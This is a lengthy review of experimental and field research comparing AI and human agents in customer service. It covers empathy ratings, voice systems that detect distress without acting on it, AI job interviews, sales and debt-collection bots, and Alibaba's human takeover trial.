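In real service encounters, people often know whether they are dealing with a human or an AI, and may be able to choose between them. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht gave participants that choice in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (2026). Participants imagined a painful event, such as arriving to visit their father and finding that he had died in his sleep. They then picked from a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" or a deck marked "AI", and received a real reply from that source. Each person did this 16 or 20 times and rated each reply. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the AI replies in the first two experiments.

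| Who wrote the human replies | Human chosen | AI replies rated higher by (points on a 7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Student research assistants (152 participants) | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Student research assistants (196 participants) | 57.8% | 0.83–0.84 |
| Crisis responders and others picked for their empathy (195 participants) | 62.1% | 0.18–0.21 |

In the third experiment, half of the events were happy. In the fourth, 148 people described events from their own lives and later received replies to some of them. Across all four experiments, people chose a human between 57% and 62% of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox* on Michael Inzlicht's website.

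The AI's lead nearly vanished against the better human writers, so its advantage depends greatly on which humans it is compared with. The research assistants each had to write 40 replies to imaginary people, which may have made them sound tired. A call-centre employee at the end of a shift is arguably in a position more like theirs than like the crisis responders', so customers might well rate an AI's words above those of the company's staff.

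People can reasonably rate an AI's message higher and still choose a person, because the rating measures the words, while the choice also reflects what it means to receive them from someone. A customer whose father has died might give an AI's message about closing the father's account 6 out of 7 and an employee's clumsier message 5. The customer may still prefer the employee's message because it shows that someone at the company knows what happened and took the trouble to write.

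Perceived effort may partly explain the preference for humans. Participants in Wenger and colleagues' experiments thought the AI replies had taken more effort than the human ones. But those who thought the humans had made relatively more effort chose them slightly more often, and perceived effort raised the ratings of human replies more than those of AI replies. People seem to value effort more when someone has to give something up to make it.

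The preference was also modest. In the first experiment, 25% of participants chose AI in most rounds, and many of the others took some replies from each deck. Curiosity may explain some of this switching, since a person with 20 free choices has little reason to stick to one deck. Workplace Insight's *People put a value on human connection* reports that participants in Rubin and colleagues' research were willing to wait days or weeks for a human reply. Few customers with a blocked bank card would wait that long for sympathy, because they need a working card quickly.

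### Detecting distress and acting on it

Written experiments give the AI a clear description of what is wrong, but on the phone the only sign may be the caller's voice. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial voice systems in June 2026: OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 Omni. All four process the sound of speech directly instead of first turning it into text.

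In one scenario, four AI systems played an emergency dispatcher calling back someone whose 911 call had been cut off. The caller was crying but said the call had been an accident and everything was fine. The right response was to have someone check that the caller was safe. Each system took the call five times under each of three sets of instructions, and 59 of the 60 calls were closed as routine. The exception was a call by a Qwen system that had been told not to end the call on the caller's words alone if the voice suggested distress. The other 19 calls with that instruction were also closed as routine, although the systems remarked on the caller's distress more often before hanging up.

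Most of the systems failed even though they could detect distress. When the researchers played the caller's opening words and asked whether the speaker sounded distressed, three of the four systems classified the crying version as distressed far more often than the calm one. The larger Qwen system did so all 20 times for the crying version and never for the calm one. Only the smaller Qwen system had trouble telling them apart, classifying 15 of 20 calm clips as distressed. A company that tested only whether its system could recognise a crying customer might approve one that would do nothing about the crying.

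Instructions worked better in a fraud scenario, in which the system played a bank employee checking a transfer of $8,400. The customer authorised the transfer in either a calm or a frightened voice. Fear could mean that someone was forcing the customer to pay.

| Instruction to the system | Frightened customer: transfer escalated or not approved | Calm customer: transfer escalated or not approved |
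|---|---|---|
| None about the voice | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Pay attention to how the customer sounds | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Also, don't approve on words alone if the voice suggests pressure | 15 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

A general reminder to pay attention had almost no effect. An explicit rule about what to do made a large difference here but hardly any in the emergency call, so a company can't assume that a rule that works in one kind of call will work in another.

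Bartelds and colleagues also tested sarcasm. A caller mockingly agreed to volunteer at a food drive, and all four systems signed the caller up in every run where they had no special instructions. An angry customer who says "wonderful, thank you so much" after a third failed call might also be taken literally.

The test was small and artificial. Software generated the callers' voices and wrote most of their lines, though five human listeners all recognised the crying, fear and sarcasm. There were only three scenarios, and no human dispatchers took the same calls for comparison. Companies may have better systems by now. But many voice agents first turn speech into text, which loses the crying. A supervisor who reads the transcript afterwards will see only a caller saying that everything is fine. Monitoring software like Alibaba's, which escalates written chats when customers seem frustrated,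 would have the same problem if it were used on transcripts of calls.

### The most human voice and the one people prefer

If sympathy from a person is worth more, companies might hope to get some of the benefit by making their software sound human. Girard, D'Avirro and colleagues (2026), in *Human-likeness and conversational preference diverge for synthesized agent speech in customer-service calls*, found that how human a voice sounds is partly separate from how much people want to talk to it. They took 120 lines that actors had improvised as customer service agents, had six commercial speech systems read the same words, and made all the recordings sound like phone calls. Listeners heard two versions of each line. The researchers asked half the listeners to choose the version that sounded more like a real person, and the other half to choose the one they would rather talk to.

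When 455 listeners compared the systems with one another, their rankings depended on whether they were asked which sounded more human or which they would rather talk to. Listeners had a 68% chance of picking Rime's system over an average system as more human, but only a 49% chance of preferring to talk to it. For Google's system, the chances were 33% and 49%. On both questions, listeners tended to choose faster speech with fewer pauses between clauses, but a livelier pitch helped only when they were asked which system they would rather talk to.

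Another 199 listeners compared the systems with the actors. They judged the system more human in 19% of comparisons but preferred to talk to it in 36%. They preferred the most popular system, from Cartesia, 49% of the time, about as often as the actor. People can therefore like talking to an artificial voice as much as to a person's, even when it sounds less human.

The listeners had no problem to solve, and nobody told them which voices were artificial, so the label penalty that Rubin and colleagues found had little chance to appear. The experiment also didn't vary listeners' moods, so companies should be careful about using the winning voice for every call. A lively voice may suit someone booking a hotel but irritate someone whose booking has just been cancelled. Together with the experiments on Jamie and on diarrhoea medicine, the results still suggest that making software seem as human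 as possible is the wrong goal.

### When to offer a person and when to offer privacy

The case for a private automated route is strongest when customers are embarrassed and their request is simple. The chatbot should clearly be a machine, and customers should be able to finish without speaking to anyone. They should still be able to reach a person, because an embarrassing problem can also be serious, but the company should ask before transferring them. Someone who chose the chatbot to avoid a human would probably find being transferred to one without warning worse than starting with one.

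Companies should offer angry customers a person early, mainly because a chatbot that fails them does extra damage. But the evidence that angry customers prefer a person is limited, and the experiments on Jamie suggest they care most about a solution. An AI agent that can refund the broken camera immediately may calm a customer better than an employee who can only apologise. If neither the agent nor the employee can fix the problem, the company should offer someone who can.

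The company should also offer a human early to people who are grieving or otherwise sad. Many will value hearing from a person even if the AI would have worded the reply better, but a sizeable minority chose AI in the experiments, so the company should let each person decide.

Offering to bring in a person isn't enough when a customer may be in danger. The crying caller insisted that nothing was wrong and would presumably have declined, and a customer coached by a fraudster might do the same. The company should bring in a person whether or not the customer asks. Given how the systems handled the crying caller, it shouldn't rely only on the AI agent to notice distress in a caller's voice, and can also use facts it already has, such as an unusual transfer or a dropped emergency call.

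Even good detection would produce many false alarms. Suppose 5% of callers are distressed, and software flags 90% of them but also 10% of the others. Out of 100 callers, it would flag 4 or 5 who are distressed and 9 or 10 who are not. This is acceptable if a flag leads to an offer of a human agent, which a calm customer can decline in a few seconds. It is much more expensive if every flag leads to a transfer, so companies should keep automatic transfers for situations where missing someone could do serious harm.

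Many customers feel several of these emotions at once. Someone who has fallen behind on the rent may be ashamed of the debt, frightened of eviction and angry about a fee. The experiments changed one emotion at a time, so they can't show which would determine whether that person prefers a human or an AI. A sensible compromise is to let that person start privately in writing and to offer a human who can also reply in writing, so they can get help without explaining the debt aloud to a stranger.

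## Field experiments that assign people to a machine or let them choose

In these field experiments, a real job, purchase or debt depended on the conversation. Job applicants in one large experiment accepted an AI interviewer and usually chose it when given the choice. Borrowers repaid less to an AI debt collector than to human callers, and customers bought far less from a sales bot when it said it was a bot. The systems ranged from scripted bots of the late 2010s to a sales agent of 2026, so some of the difference in results comes from the technology. The purpose of the conversation also seems to matter.

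### Job interviews by voice

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment run with PSG Global Solutions, a firm that recruits staff for other companies. The applicants wanted entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines that paid about $280 to $435 a month. Between March and June 2025 the firm received 70,884 applications and found 67,056 of them eligible. It randomly assigned 40,103 of the eligible applicants to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and 13,396 to a choice between the two. The researchers registered their plan, as *Voice AI and Job Interviews*, just before the experiment began.

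The AI interviewer transcribed the applicant's speech, used a language model to compose a reply and read it aloud. It followed the same interview guide as the recruiters and could ask follow-up questions. At the start of the call, it told applicants that it was an AI and that a person would make the hiring decision. After the interview, applicants took a language and reasoning test. A recruiter then reviewed the recording, transcript and test scores and decided whether to make an offer. Jabarian explained in Chicago Booth Review's *Are AI Interviews Better?* (2025) that applicants in the AI group did not speak to a recruiter before that decision.

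| Share of applications | Human interviewer | AI interviewer | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led to an offer | 8.70% | 9.73% | 12% |
| Led to a start in the job | 5.63% | 6.62% | 18% |
| Led to at least a month in the job | 4.62% | 5.42% | 17% |

For every 1,000 applications, the AI interviews produced about ten more offers, ten more people who started work and eight more who were still there a month later. These figures count everyone the firm assigned to each interviewer, including people whose interview broke down. When the researchers asked the firm's recruiters to predict retention, 48% thought it would be lower after AI interviews and only 13% thought it would be higher. In their 2026 revision, Jabarian and Henkel add that the people hired after AI interviews were no less productive.

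The researchers think the AI collected more useful information. It covered at least ten of the 14 topics in the interview guide in half of its interviews, while recruiters did so in a quarter of theirs. Part of that gap arose because recruiters more often chose to end an interview early when an applicant failed to meet a requirement.

The way the firm organised its reviews may also have contributed. Recruiters who conducted an interview also made the decision about the applicant, but those who reviewed an AI interview had never spoken to the person. The experiment changed both who conducted the interview and whether the interviewer made the decision. Recruiters gave the AI interviews higher scores but relied on those scores less, and put more weight on the language test. If one recruiter conducted the interview and another made the decision, a firm might get some of the same improvement without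 AI.

The firm supplied the data but had no role in the analysis. After the study ended, Jabarian became an unpaid adviser to the firm and renewed his research partnership with it.

### What applicants thought of the AI

Applicants rated their willingness to recommend the firm at 8.97 out of 10 after an AI interview and 8.84 after a human one, a difference that could be due to chance. They found the AI less natural to talk to, but only 3.30% of those it interviewed felt discriminated against because of their gender, compared with 5.98% of those interviewed by a recruiter. Applicants who received an offer were about equally likely to accept it (92% after an AI interview and 94% after a human one).

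Only 14% of the applicants who received the survey completed it, and those who had given up on the AI were probably less likely to do so. The interview transcripts give a better idea of how often things went wrong. In 5% of the AI interviews, the applicant refused to continue with an AI, and in another 7% the AI had a technical fault. The firm could tolerate these failures because it had plenty of applicants, but a customer with a blocked bank card needs another way to get help.

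### Why 78% chose the AI

When the firm let applicants choose, 78% of those who made a choice picked the AI. They made this choice with a job at stake, and it is the opposite of what most consumers say in surveys that they want.

The simplest explanation is convenience, since applicants could talk to the AI at any time, including right after receiving the invitation. Jabarian told Chicago Booth Review that he thought availability was a key reason, but in Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*, he says the choice is "not just a convenience issue".

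Among people who applied to the firm remotely, 82% chose the AI, compared with 69% of those who walked into a recruitment centre, where they would also take the AI's call. Flexible scheduling is worth less to someone who has already made the trip, so it may explain some of the gap, but most walk-in applicants still chose the AI.

However, the two groups also differed in other ways. People who go to a recruitment centre may be more comfortable with face-to-face conversation, and some may have chosen the AI to avoid waiting for a free recruiter. Recruiters also put the choice to walk-in applicants in person, whereas the AI called remote applicants who didn't reply in time, explained how it worked and then asked them to choose. Some of these remote applicants may have chosen the AI simply because they were already talking to it.

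Attitudes to AI made only a modest difference to whether applicants chose it. Of those who expected AI to affect them positively at work, 77% chose it, compared with 65% of those who expected a negative effect.

Applicants who chose the AI to save time may have been mistaken. Among people who applied remotely and eventually started work, those assigned to the AI typically had their interview about five hours sooner. But recruiters then took a median of 6.7 days to make an offer, compared with 2.6 days after a human interview. Getting from application to first day at work took 22 days with the AI and 19 with a recruiter. Automating the interview moved the wait for a recruiter to the offer stage, where applicants couldn't see it when they chose.

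### When the choice counts against the applicant

Applicants who chose the AI did slightly worse on the tests than those who chose a recruiter. They averaged 3.14 out of 6 in language and 47.5 out of 100 in reasoning, compared with 3.37 and 49.8. A firm that noticed this pattern could treat the choice as evidence about an applicant. Jabarian and Reshidi used data from the experiment to model the effects of firms doing this, and Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* summarises their results.

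In the model, applicants choose the interviewer they expect to look stronger to. Suppose that 500 of 1,000 applicants are strong and 500 are weak, and that 350 of the strong ones and 430 of the weak ones choose the AI. Then 45% of those who chose the AI are strong (350 out of 780), compared with 68% of those who chose a recruiter (150 out of 220). If two applicants have identical interviews and test scores, a firm that knows these figures will favour the one who chose the recruiter.

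Weaker applicants could also choose the recruiter, but they expect to do worse with the recruiter. Random assignment avoids this dilemma because the interviewer they get reveals nothing about them. The table shows who gains and who loses when applicants can choose instead of being assigned at random.

| What the firm does with the choice | Firm | Stronger applicants | Weaker applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
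| Ignores it | Loses | Gain overall, as a group with weaker applicants | Gain overall, as a group with stronger applicants |
| Uses it without applicants knowing | Gains | Gain | Lose |
| Uses it, and applicants know | Gains slightly | Gain slightly | Lose |

Applicants pick the interviewer that makes them look better, so a firm that ignores their choice hires more people who are a poor match. Firms therefore have a reason to take the choice into account.

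These are predictions from a model, and the experiment doesn't show that PSG penalised anyone for choosing the AI. Recruiters who reviewed remote interviews knew whether the AI had conducted them but not whether the applicant had chosen it, because the firm also assigned many people to the AI at random. If every applicant could choose, anyone who saw the transcript would know which interviewer the applicant had chosen.

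Chicago Booth suggests that policymakers may need to limit how firms use such data or require them to assign interviewers arbitrarily. Arbitrary assignment would protect weaker applicants but would stop them from choosing a human. The same problem could arise in customer service if companies began to treat a request for a person as a sign that the customer is difficult or dishonest.

### Applicants who drop out

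Automated interviews can also deter people before the interview starts. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three kinds of technology job in the United States from April 2024 and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different procedures. Some had to record answers to questions on a platform with no interviewer, others had a live online interview, and a control group had no interview.

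Recorded interviews reduced the share of applicants who continued by 45 percentage points (about 53%) compared with the control group, and live interviews reduced it by 17 points (20%). Only 94 people were in the live group, so the 17-point estimate is imprecise, but the difference between the two kinds of interview is too large to be due to chance. In a separate experiment with more than 600 people, participants believed that employers invited more candidates to recorded interviews, which made their own chances seem lower. They also considered recorded interviews less fair.

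The recording platform did not converse with applicants, so this result is weak evidence about an AI that does. But many people also skip interviews with AI that can ask follow-up questions. In *Better Together* (2025), researchers invited 4,323 applicants to such an interview, which took 30 to 40 minutes, and 1,108 completed it. It is unclear how many would have attended an equally long interview with a person. PSG's interviews took only 10 to 20 minutes, which may have helped its AI keep applicants.

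### A sales bot that introduces itself

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Machines vs. Humans*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to a tightly structured sales call from a bot or a human worker, offering a loan renewal. When the bot did not disclose that it was a bot, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it disclosed this before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to slightly below the level of inexperienced workers.

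The software was equally capable in both cases, so the drop came from customers' beliefs about it or their dislike of dealing with it. Luo and colleagues report that customers judged the disclosed bot to be less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop was smaller when the bot disclosed itself later or when customers had used AI before. This gives companies a reason to disclose late, but customers who learn only after agreeing to a loan that they were talking to a bot have lost the chance to refuse the conversation. Some laws now require companies to disclose that a customer is dealing with a bot.

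The 79.7% figure is probably too high for 2026. The experiment took place at least three years before ChatGPT's release, and many more customers now have experience with AI, which softened the effect in the experiment. The customers also hadn't asked for the call. When an unexpected sales call opens with a voice saying it is a bot, people can easily mistake it for spam, and hanging up takes almost no effort.

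### AI debt collectors

Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, studied a large Chinese consumer lender that used both human and AI callers to chase late payments. The records cover April 2021 to December 2023. The AI could understand speech, but it sorted borrowers' answers into seven types and replied from a script, in a voice easily recognised as synthetic.

Each month the lender randomly selected 10% of the larger debts of people who were late for the second time. Human callers handled half of these debts throughout. AI callers handled the other half until the fifth day after the due date, when human callers took over. The table shows how far repayments in the AI-first group lagged behind those in the human-only group.

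| Days overdue | Gap in repayments (percentage points of the overdue amount) |
|---|---|
| 2 | 9 |
| 5 | 12 |
| 10 | 2 |
| 30 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 0.7 |

By day 5, human callers had collected about half of the overdue money and the AI about 38%. Most of the gap closed when people took over from the AI, but a small part lasted for the rest of the year. Borrowers whom the AI had called first were also more likely to miss their next monthly payment (about 62% versus 60%), and the difference was still 1.3 percentage points a year later.

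Choi and colleagues suspect that the AI alienated borrowers from the lender. To check whether any poor start does lasting damage, they looked at borrowers whose first call came on a weekend or from an inexperienced person. These borrowers also repaid less at first, but the gap disappeared within days. This fits their suspicion, but even those human calls were much more effective than the AI's, so a person as ineffective as the AI might have done the same lasting damage.

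The lender also left almost all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently. Choi and colleagues compared debts just below this limit with debts just above it, which human callers took over by day 6. The AI was about 9 percentage points behind after a month and 5 points behind after a year.

Borrowers were about as likely to end the call within ten seconds whether the caller was an AI or a person. But on the first day of calls, conversations with the AI were about half a minute shorter, and the share of borrowers who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower.

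Promises to the AI also seemed less binding. Borrowers who promised a human caller that they would pay were 25 percentage points more likely to do so that day than borrowers who made no promise. With the AI, the difference was 13 points. This doesn't prove that promises to an AI are less binding, because borrowers decided for themselves whether to promise. Human callers also phoned more often, but Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer gaps between the AI's calls explain less than 2 points of the 9-point difference on the first day.

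These results measure how well each caller served the lender. A borrower who resists an AI's pressure may keep money needed for rent, or may end up with late fees and a damaged credit record. We can't tell from the experiment which caller was better for borrowers.

### Voice systems at phone companies

Research on people who phone a company for help is more directly relevant to customer service. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Voice-based AI in call center customer service*, studied a large telecommunications company that introduced a voice AI of the kind that replaces phone menus. Customers spent longer with the machine and asked for a person more often, but only at first. Demand for a person also rose when the AI failed to recognise what customers said. The system is older than today's AI agents, since an earlier version of the paper, *Effects of Voice-Based Artificial Intelligence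 (AI) in Customer Service*, dates from 2020.

Li and Liu (2021), in *Does Voice-based AI Improve Call Center Operational Performance?*, also studied a telecommunications call centre, possibly the same one, since Liu worked on both papers. The average call became longer after the company introduced the AI, and the number of calls per day did not change significantly. An event study like this one can't fully rule out that other changes at the company around the same time affected the results.

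The new voice AI replaced another machine, so these studies don't show whether customers would accept it instead of a person. They do suggest that some customers ask for a person because the machine fails rather than because they always prefer one, so better speech recognition should reduce those requests.

### A sales agent from 2026

Field experiments with 2026 systems are still rare. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested an AI sales agent called Javo on live websites from May to September 2026. Twenty of the sites, which mostly sold furniture, hotel stays and holiday rentals, already had employees answering live chats. Software randomly offered visitors to these sites either Javo or an employee. Javo introduced itself as an AI and could pass visitors to a person on request.

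Among visitors who started a chat, 11.26% of those who talked to Javo and 11.20% of those who talked to an employee went on to buy, book or leave a serious enquiry. Average satisfaction was 4.42 out of 5 with Javo and 4.43 with employees. A conversation cost $0.06 with Javo and $3.40 with an employee. If these figures are right, an AI can now sell as well as ordinary staff even when it discloses that it is an AI, at least to people who open the chat themselves.

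There are good reasons for caution. Tannenbaum is the study's only author and founded the company that sells Javo. He did not register the study in advance and reports no independent statistical review. Under the paper's plan, Javo would count as no worse than employees if it fell short of them by up to 10%, but the results use a limit of 7%. Two ways of averaging the effect on revenue across sites also produced exactly the same estimate and margin of error, which would be a surprising coincidence. The software randomised which chat visitors saw, but visitors decided whether to use it, so those who opened a chat with an AI may have differed from those who opened one with a named employee.

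Across all 100 sites in the study, Javo's conversion rate was about 22% higher than that of OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.2 in the same role. If the same was true on the 20 sites with staff, GPT-5.2 sold less than the employees did. Stronger general-purpose models have come out since, so the comparison is dated.

### What separates acceptance from rejection

People seem more willing to deal with a machine when they want something from the conversation. Applicants wanted a job, and visitors who opened a chat were already considering a purchase. But borrowers were being asked for money, and the customers in Luo and colleagues' study had not asked for a call. The purpose of the call can't explain everything, though, because customers on the same sales calls turned away only when they knew they were talking to a bot. When they didn't know, the bot did as well as proficient workers.

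Choi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people found it less unpleasant to do something wrong in front of a machine than in front of a person. That would help explain why borrowers found it easier to break a promise to the AI. Feeling less judged may have benefited applicants, since fewer of them felt that the AI had discriminated against them. A customer who has fallen behind on a bill might therefore prefer to explain this to an AI, even if the company would collect more money by using a person.

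People may also care whether a human makes the final decision, but the interview experiment can't show how much, because recruiters made the decision in every group. The 78% were choosing only who would ask the questions. *AI-Enabled Job Markets & Market Participation* reports a field experiment with 4,562 jobseekers, in which participation was about a quarter lower among those told that AI would match them with employers than among those told that a human would, or told nothing about it. Those told about AI may have objected to being judged by it, or they may have stayed away because they expected AI matching to bring more competition, which is the study's focus.

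Job applicants are most like people who apply for a loan or a benefit, since both provide information and then wait for a decision. The interview experiment suggests that letting an AI interview loan and benefit applicants could work well, provided that the AI is reliable and there are enough employees to make decisions promptly. But PSG's applicants were mostly in their twenties, wanted jobs that involve talking to strangers, and had reason to cooperate with whatever the firm proposed, so an older claimant who struggles on the phone might choose differently.

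Applicants differ from a customer with a disputed charge, who wants the company to fix something. Debtors differ even more, because the company wants something from them. The lasting effect of the AI's calls could still matter for customer service. If a few days of dealing with a poor AI make people slightly less cooperative for a year, a company that judges its chatbot by containment will never notice the change.

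A more direct test would randomly assign customers with a real problem to a current AI agent that can issue refunds, an employee with the same powers, or a choice between the two. The researchers would then check whether the problem stayed solved.

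## Field evidence on handing a customer over to a person

Handing a customer over to a person helps only if that person can still put things right. In a large experiment at Alibaba, workers who took over from an AI agent served customers as well as usual when the problem was beyond the agent's abilities, but much worse when the customer was already frustrated. Most of the fall in customers' ratings came from chats that no person took over. Experiments at a meal delivery company and a telecommunications company suggest that customers' behavior also depends on whether they believe a person is there.

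### What Alibaba randomised

Wang and colleagues studied 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats on Taobao, Alibaba's online marketplace, in August 2024. Alibaba considered 5.8% of these chats suitable for its AI agent, because they concerned standard issues that the agent could settle by following the workers' written procedures. Alibaba had developed the agent three months earlier, and it was far weaker than the agents of late 2026.

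For the first two weeks of August, people handled every chat. From 15 August, 302 randomly chosen workers supervised the AI agent on the chats suitable for it and handled the rest of their chats themselves, while the other 345 continued to handle all of theirs. The table shows how results changed for the supervising workers compared with the others.

| Chats | Duration | Retrial rate (percentage points) | Average rating (out of 5) |
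|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable for the agent | −16.8% | +2.3 (not significant) | −0.412 |
| Unsuitable | −1.8% | +0.2 (not significant) | +0.091 |
| All | −3.2% | +0.3 (not significant) | +0.055 (not significant) |

The agent clearly saved time and lowered ratings, but whether it solved problems as well as people did is less certain. For suitable chats, the result is compatible with anything from a slight fall in the retrial rate to a rise of about five percentage points. When the researchers analysed the data by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 percentage points.

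Customers with unsuitable problems benefited even though they never dealt with the agent. Workers who supervised it switched away from these customers' chats less often and spent about six seconds less per chat on other things. Because unsuitable chats were 16 times as common, their small gain in ratings outweighed the larger loss on suitable ones (0.942 × 0.091 = 0.086, compared with 0.058 × 0.412 = 0.024). A manager who looked only at the overall rating would therefore miss that customers with routine questions liked the service much less.

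### How each chat ended

Wang and colleagues divided the agent's chats into technical escalations (a problem beyond the agent's abilities), emotional escalations (a frustrated customer), human-initiated takeovers (the worker stepped in before the monitoring software did) and chats the agent finished alone.

In one example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no issue. The worker who took over found a service fee that the customer hadn't claimed and refunded that too.

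Because Alibaba couldn't randomise how a chat would end, Wang and colleagues matched 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish. They matched on the type of problem, the tone and urgency of the customer's first message, the customer's history and the worker's record.

| How the chat ended | Share of the agent's chats | Duration | Retrial rate (percentage points) | Average rating | Rated chats compared |
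|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation | 44.1% | +21% | +0.4 (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) | 1,667 |
| Emotional escalation | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 | −0.928 | 446 |
| Human-initiated takeover | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 (borderline) | −0.524 | 418 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.858 | 1,208 |

The changes in duration in this table differ from those in the paper, which gives 19.1%, 40.8%, 9.5% and −64.6%. The researchers measured duration on a logarithmic scale and read the results directly as percentages, which is accurate only for small changes. The exact conversion used in the table also changes the 16.8% reduction for all suitable chats to 15.5%.

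Technical escalations took longer, but customers rated them about the same as chats with a person throughout and came back about as often. Participants in the waiting experiments disliked transfers, but these transfers were unusually easy for customers. The worker was already assigned to the chat and could read it, so the customer didn't have to find a phone number or start again.

### Where the lost rating points came from

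Multiplying each change in ratings by the share of chats it affected shows how much each group contributed to the average loss. If technical escalations count as zero, the sum is:

(0.441 × 0) + (0.086 × −0.928) + (0.123 × −0.524) + (0.350 × −0.858) ≈ −0.44

Chats that the agent finished alone account for 0.30 of the 0.44 points, or about two thirds. Emotional escalations account for 0.08 and human-initiated takeovers for 0.06.

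The total is reassuringly close to the loss of 0.412 points in the randomised comparison. The split between groups is less certain because it depends on the matched chats showing how the same customers would have rated a person, and on the few customers who left ratings resembling the rest. Customers were more likely to leave a rating after an emotional escalation, but weighting the groups by rated chats instead of all chats only lowers the share of the loss from unescalated chats to 62%.

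A more serious problem is that the researchers matched chats on how they began, while the four groups depend on what happened later. A chat with the agent counts as an emotional escalation only if the customer became frustrated, but the matching chat with a worker may have gone smoothly. Some of the frustrated customers would have been unhappy with a worker too, so the agent probably did less than 0.928 points of damage in this group. In the chats that the agent finished alone, its true effect may be worse than −0.858, because nothing in those chats triggered an alarm, while some of the matching chats with workers probably went badly. Correcting both errors would increase the share of the loss that came from chats no person took over.

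Better human takeovers could therefore have recovered only part of the loss. If every takeover had gone as well as the technical escalations, the average loss would still have been about 0.30 points. To recover the rest, Alibaba would have had to improve the AI agent or transfer some customers to a person even when nothing had obviously gone wrong.

A right to ask for a person might do that, but the experiment didn't test one. In the process Wang and colleagues describe, the monitoring software or the worker started every escalation. Some customers who finished with the agent might have asked for a person if the chat had let them, and rated the service higher as a result. Others may have disliked the agent, but not enough to want a chat twice as long.

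Repeat contacts matter as well as ratings. Customers in emotional escalations were more likely to come back about the same problem, while those who finished with the agent were not. A regulator who cares mainly about whether companies solve problems should therefore worry more about the 8.6% than their share of the rating loss suggests.

Wang and colleagues think the agent's style of communication explains the low ratings of unescalated chats. Another experiment at Alibaba, reported in *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026), fits this explanation. It tested an AI assistant that diagnosed after-sales problems and drafted solutions for human workers, who could use, edit or ignore its suggestions. Ratings rose, but customers were about as likely as before to return with the same problem within three days.

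Customer ratings fell when AI replaced the person in the conversation and rose when it helped the person, but repeat contacts didn't clearly change in either experiment. This may be because customers rate how the conversation went, while their chance of having to come back depends more on what Alibaba's procedures allow. The comparison is only suggestive because the two systems dealt with different kinds of problem. The fifth of workers with the best previous ratings received lower ratings and more repeat contacts when they used the AI assistant.

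A more capable agent could lower the average rating before raising it. If an improved agent could finish all the chats that ended in technical escalations, but customers still rated each one 0.858 points below a chat with a person, the average loss would grow from 0.44 to about 0.82 points. But newer agents probably also communicate better. In Tannenbaum's 2026 trial, customers rated the AI sales agent and human employees almost equally, though those customers were shopping rather than trying to fix a problem.

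### Why late takeovers failed

Customers whose chats ended in emotional escalations started out about as calm as other customers. On a scale of negative emotion from 1 to 5, their first messages averaged 1.73, compared with 1.84 for technical escalations and 1.66 for chats the agent finished alone. Their frustration built up during the chat, so Alibaba couldn't have identified them by screening opening messages.

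The software also tended to trigger emotional escalations late in a chat, when customers were already very frustrated, whereas technical escalations and human-initiated takeovers happened much earlier. Judging by the averages, customers in emotional escalations had roughly seven exchanges with the agent before a person arrived, compared with about three in technical escalations.

Workers then put less effort into these chats, as the table shows. The solution scores come from a language model that rated the workers' messages, and its ratings closely matched those of human reviewers.

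| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Human-initiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker's messages | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Quality of solutions (1 to 3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1 to 3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

Workers showed about as much empathy to frustrated customers as to others, but did less to solve their problems. Wang and colleagues suggest this may be learned helplessness, in which people stop trying because they expect to fail. A worker who takes over an angry customer and a long record of failed answers may decide that nothing will earn a good rating.

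Lower effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Apart from the drop in initiative, the differences are modest, and they could be a result of failure as well as a cause. A customer who has given up sends fewer messages for the worker to answer, and some problems may have had no good solution. The researchers also note that workers contributed a smaller share of the exchanges in emotional escalations (43%, compared with 65% in technical ones), but any late takeover would reduce that share regardless of effort.

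Human-initiated takeovers are the best evidence that stepping in earlier helps. Their retrial rate differs from that of emotional escalations by about nine percentage points, too large a difference to be due to chance. The difference in ratings is less convincing, at only about 1.6 times its standard error. Workers also chose which chats to take over and may have picked those they thought they could fix.

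Ratings didn't fully recover even when workers intervened early and put in normal effort. They were half a point lower after human-initiated takeovers but no lower after technical escalations, where workers put in about as much effort. Perhaps workers took over when they noticed early signs of trouble that the matching couldn't capture.

Companies should act on signs that the AI agent is failing instead of waiting for the customer to get angry. A customer may still be polite after rejecting two answers or asking the same question twice. This also matters for rules on timing, because a quick connection to a person helps less if the wait is measured only from when the customer has lost patience.

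### Replies too fast to seem human

A customer who has just struggled with a chatbot may not believe that a person has taken over. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent* describes an experiment by Shunyuan Zhang and Das Narayandas with 138 customer service agents and more than 250,000 conversations. With an AI tool that suggested replies, the human agents answered 22% faster and wrote more empathetic and informative messages.

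If a human agent replied very quickly after a chatbot had failed, customers suspected they were still talking to a bot. Slower replies helped rebuild trust and improved the tone of customers' messages. This is surprising because companies usually treat fast replies as a sign of good service.

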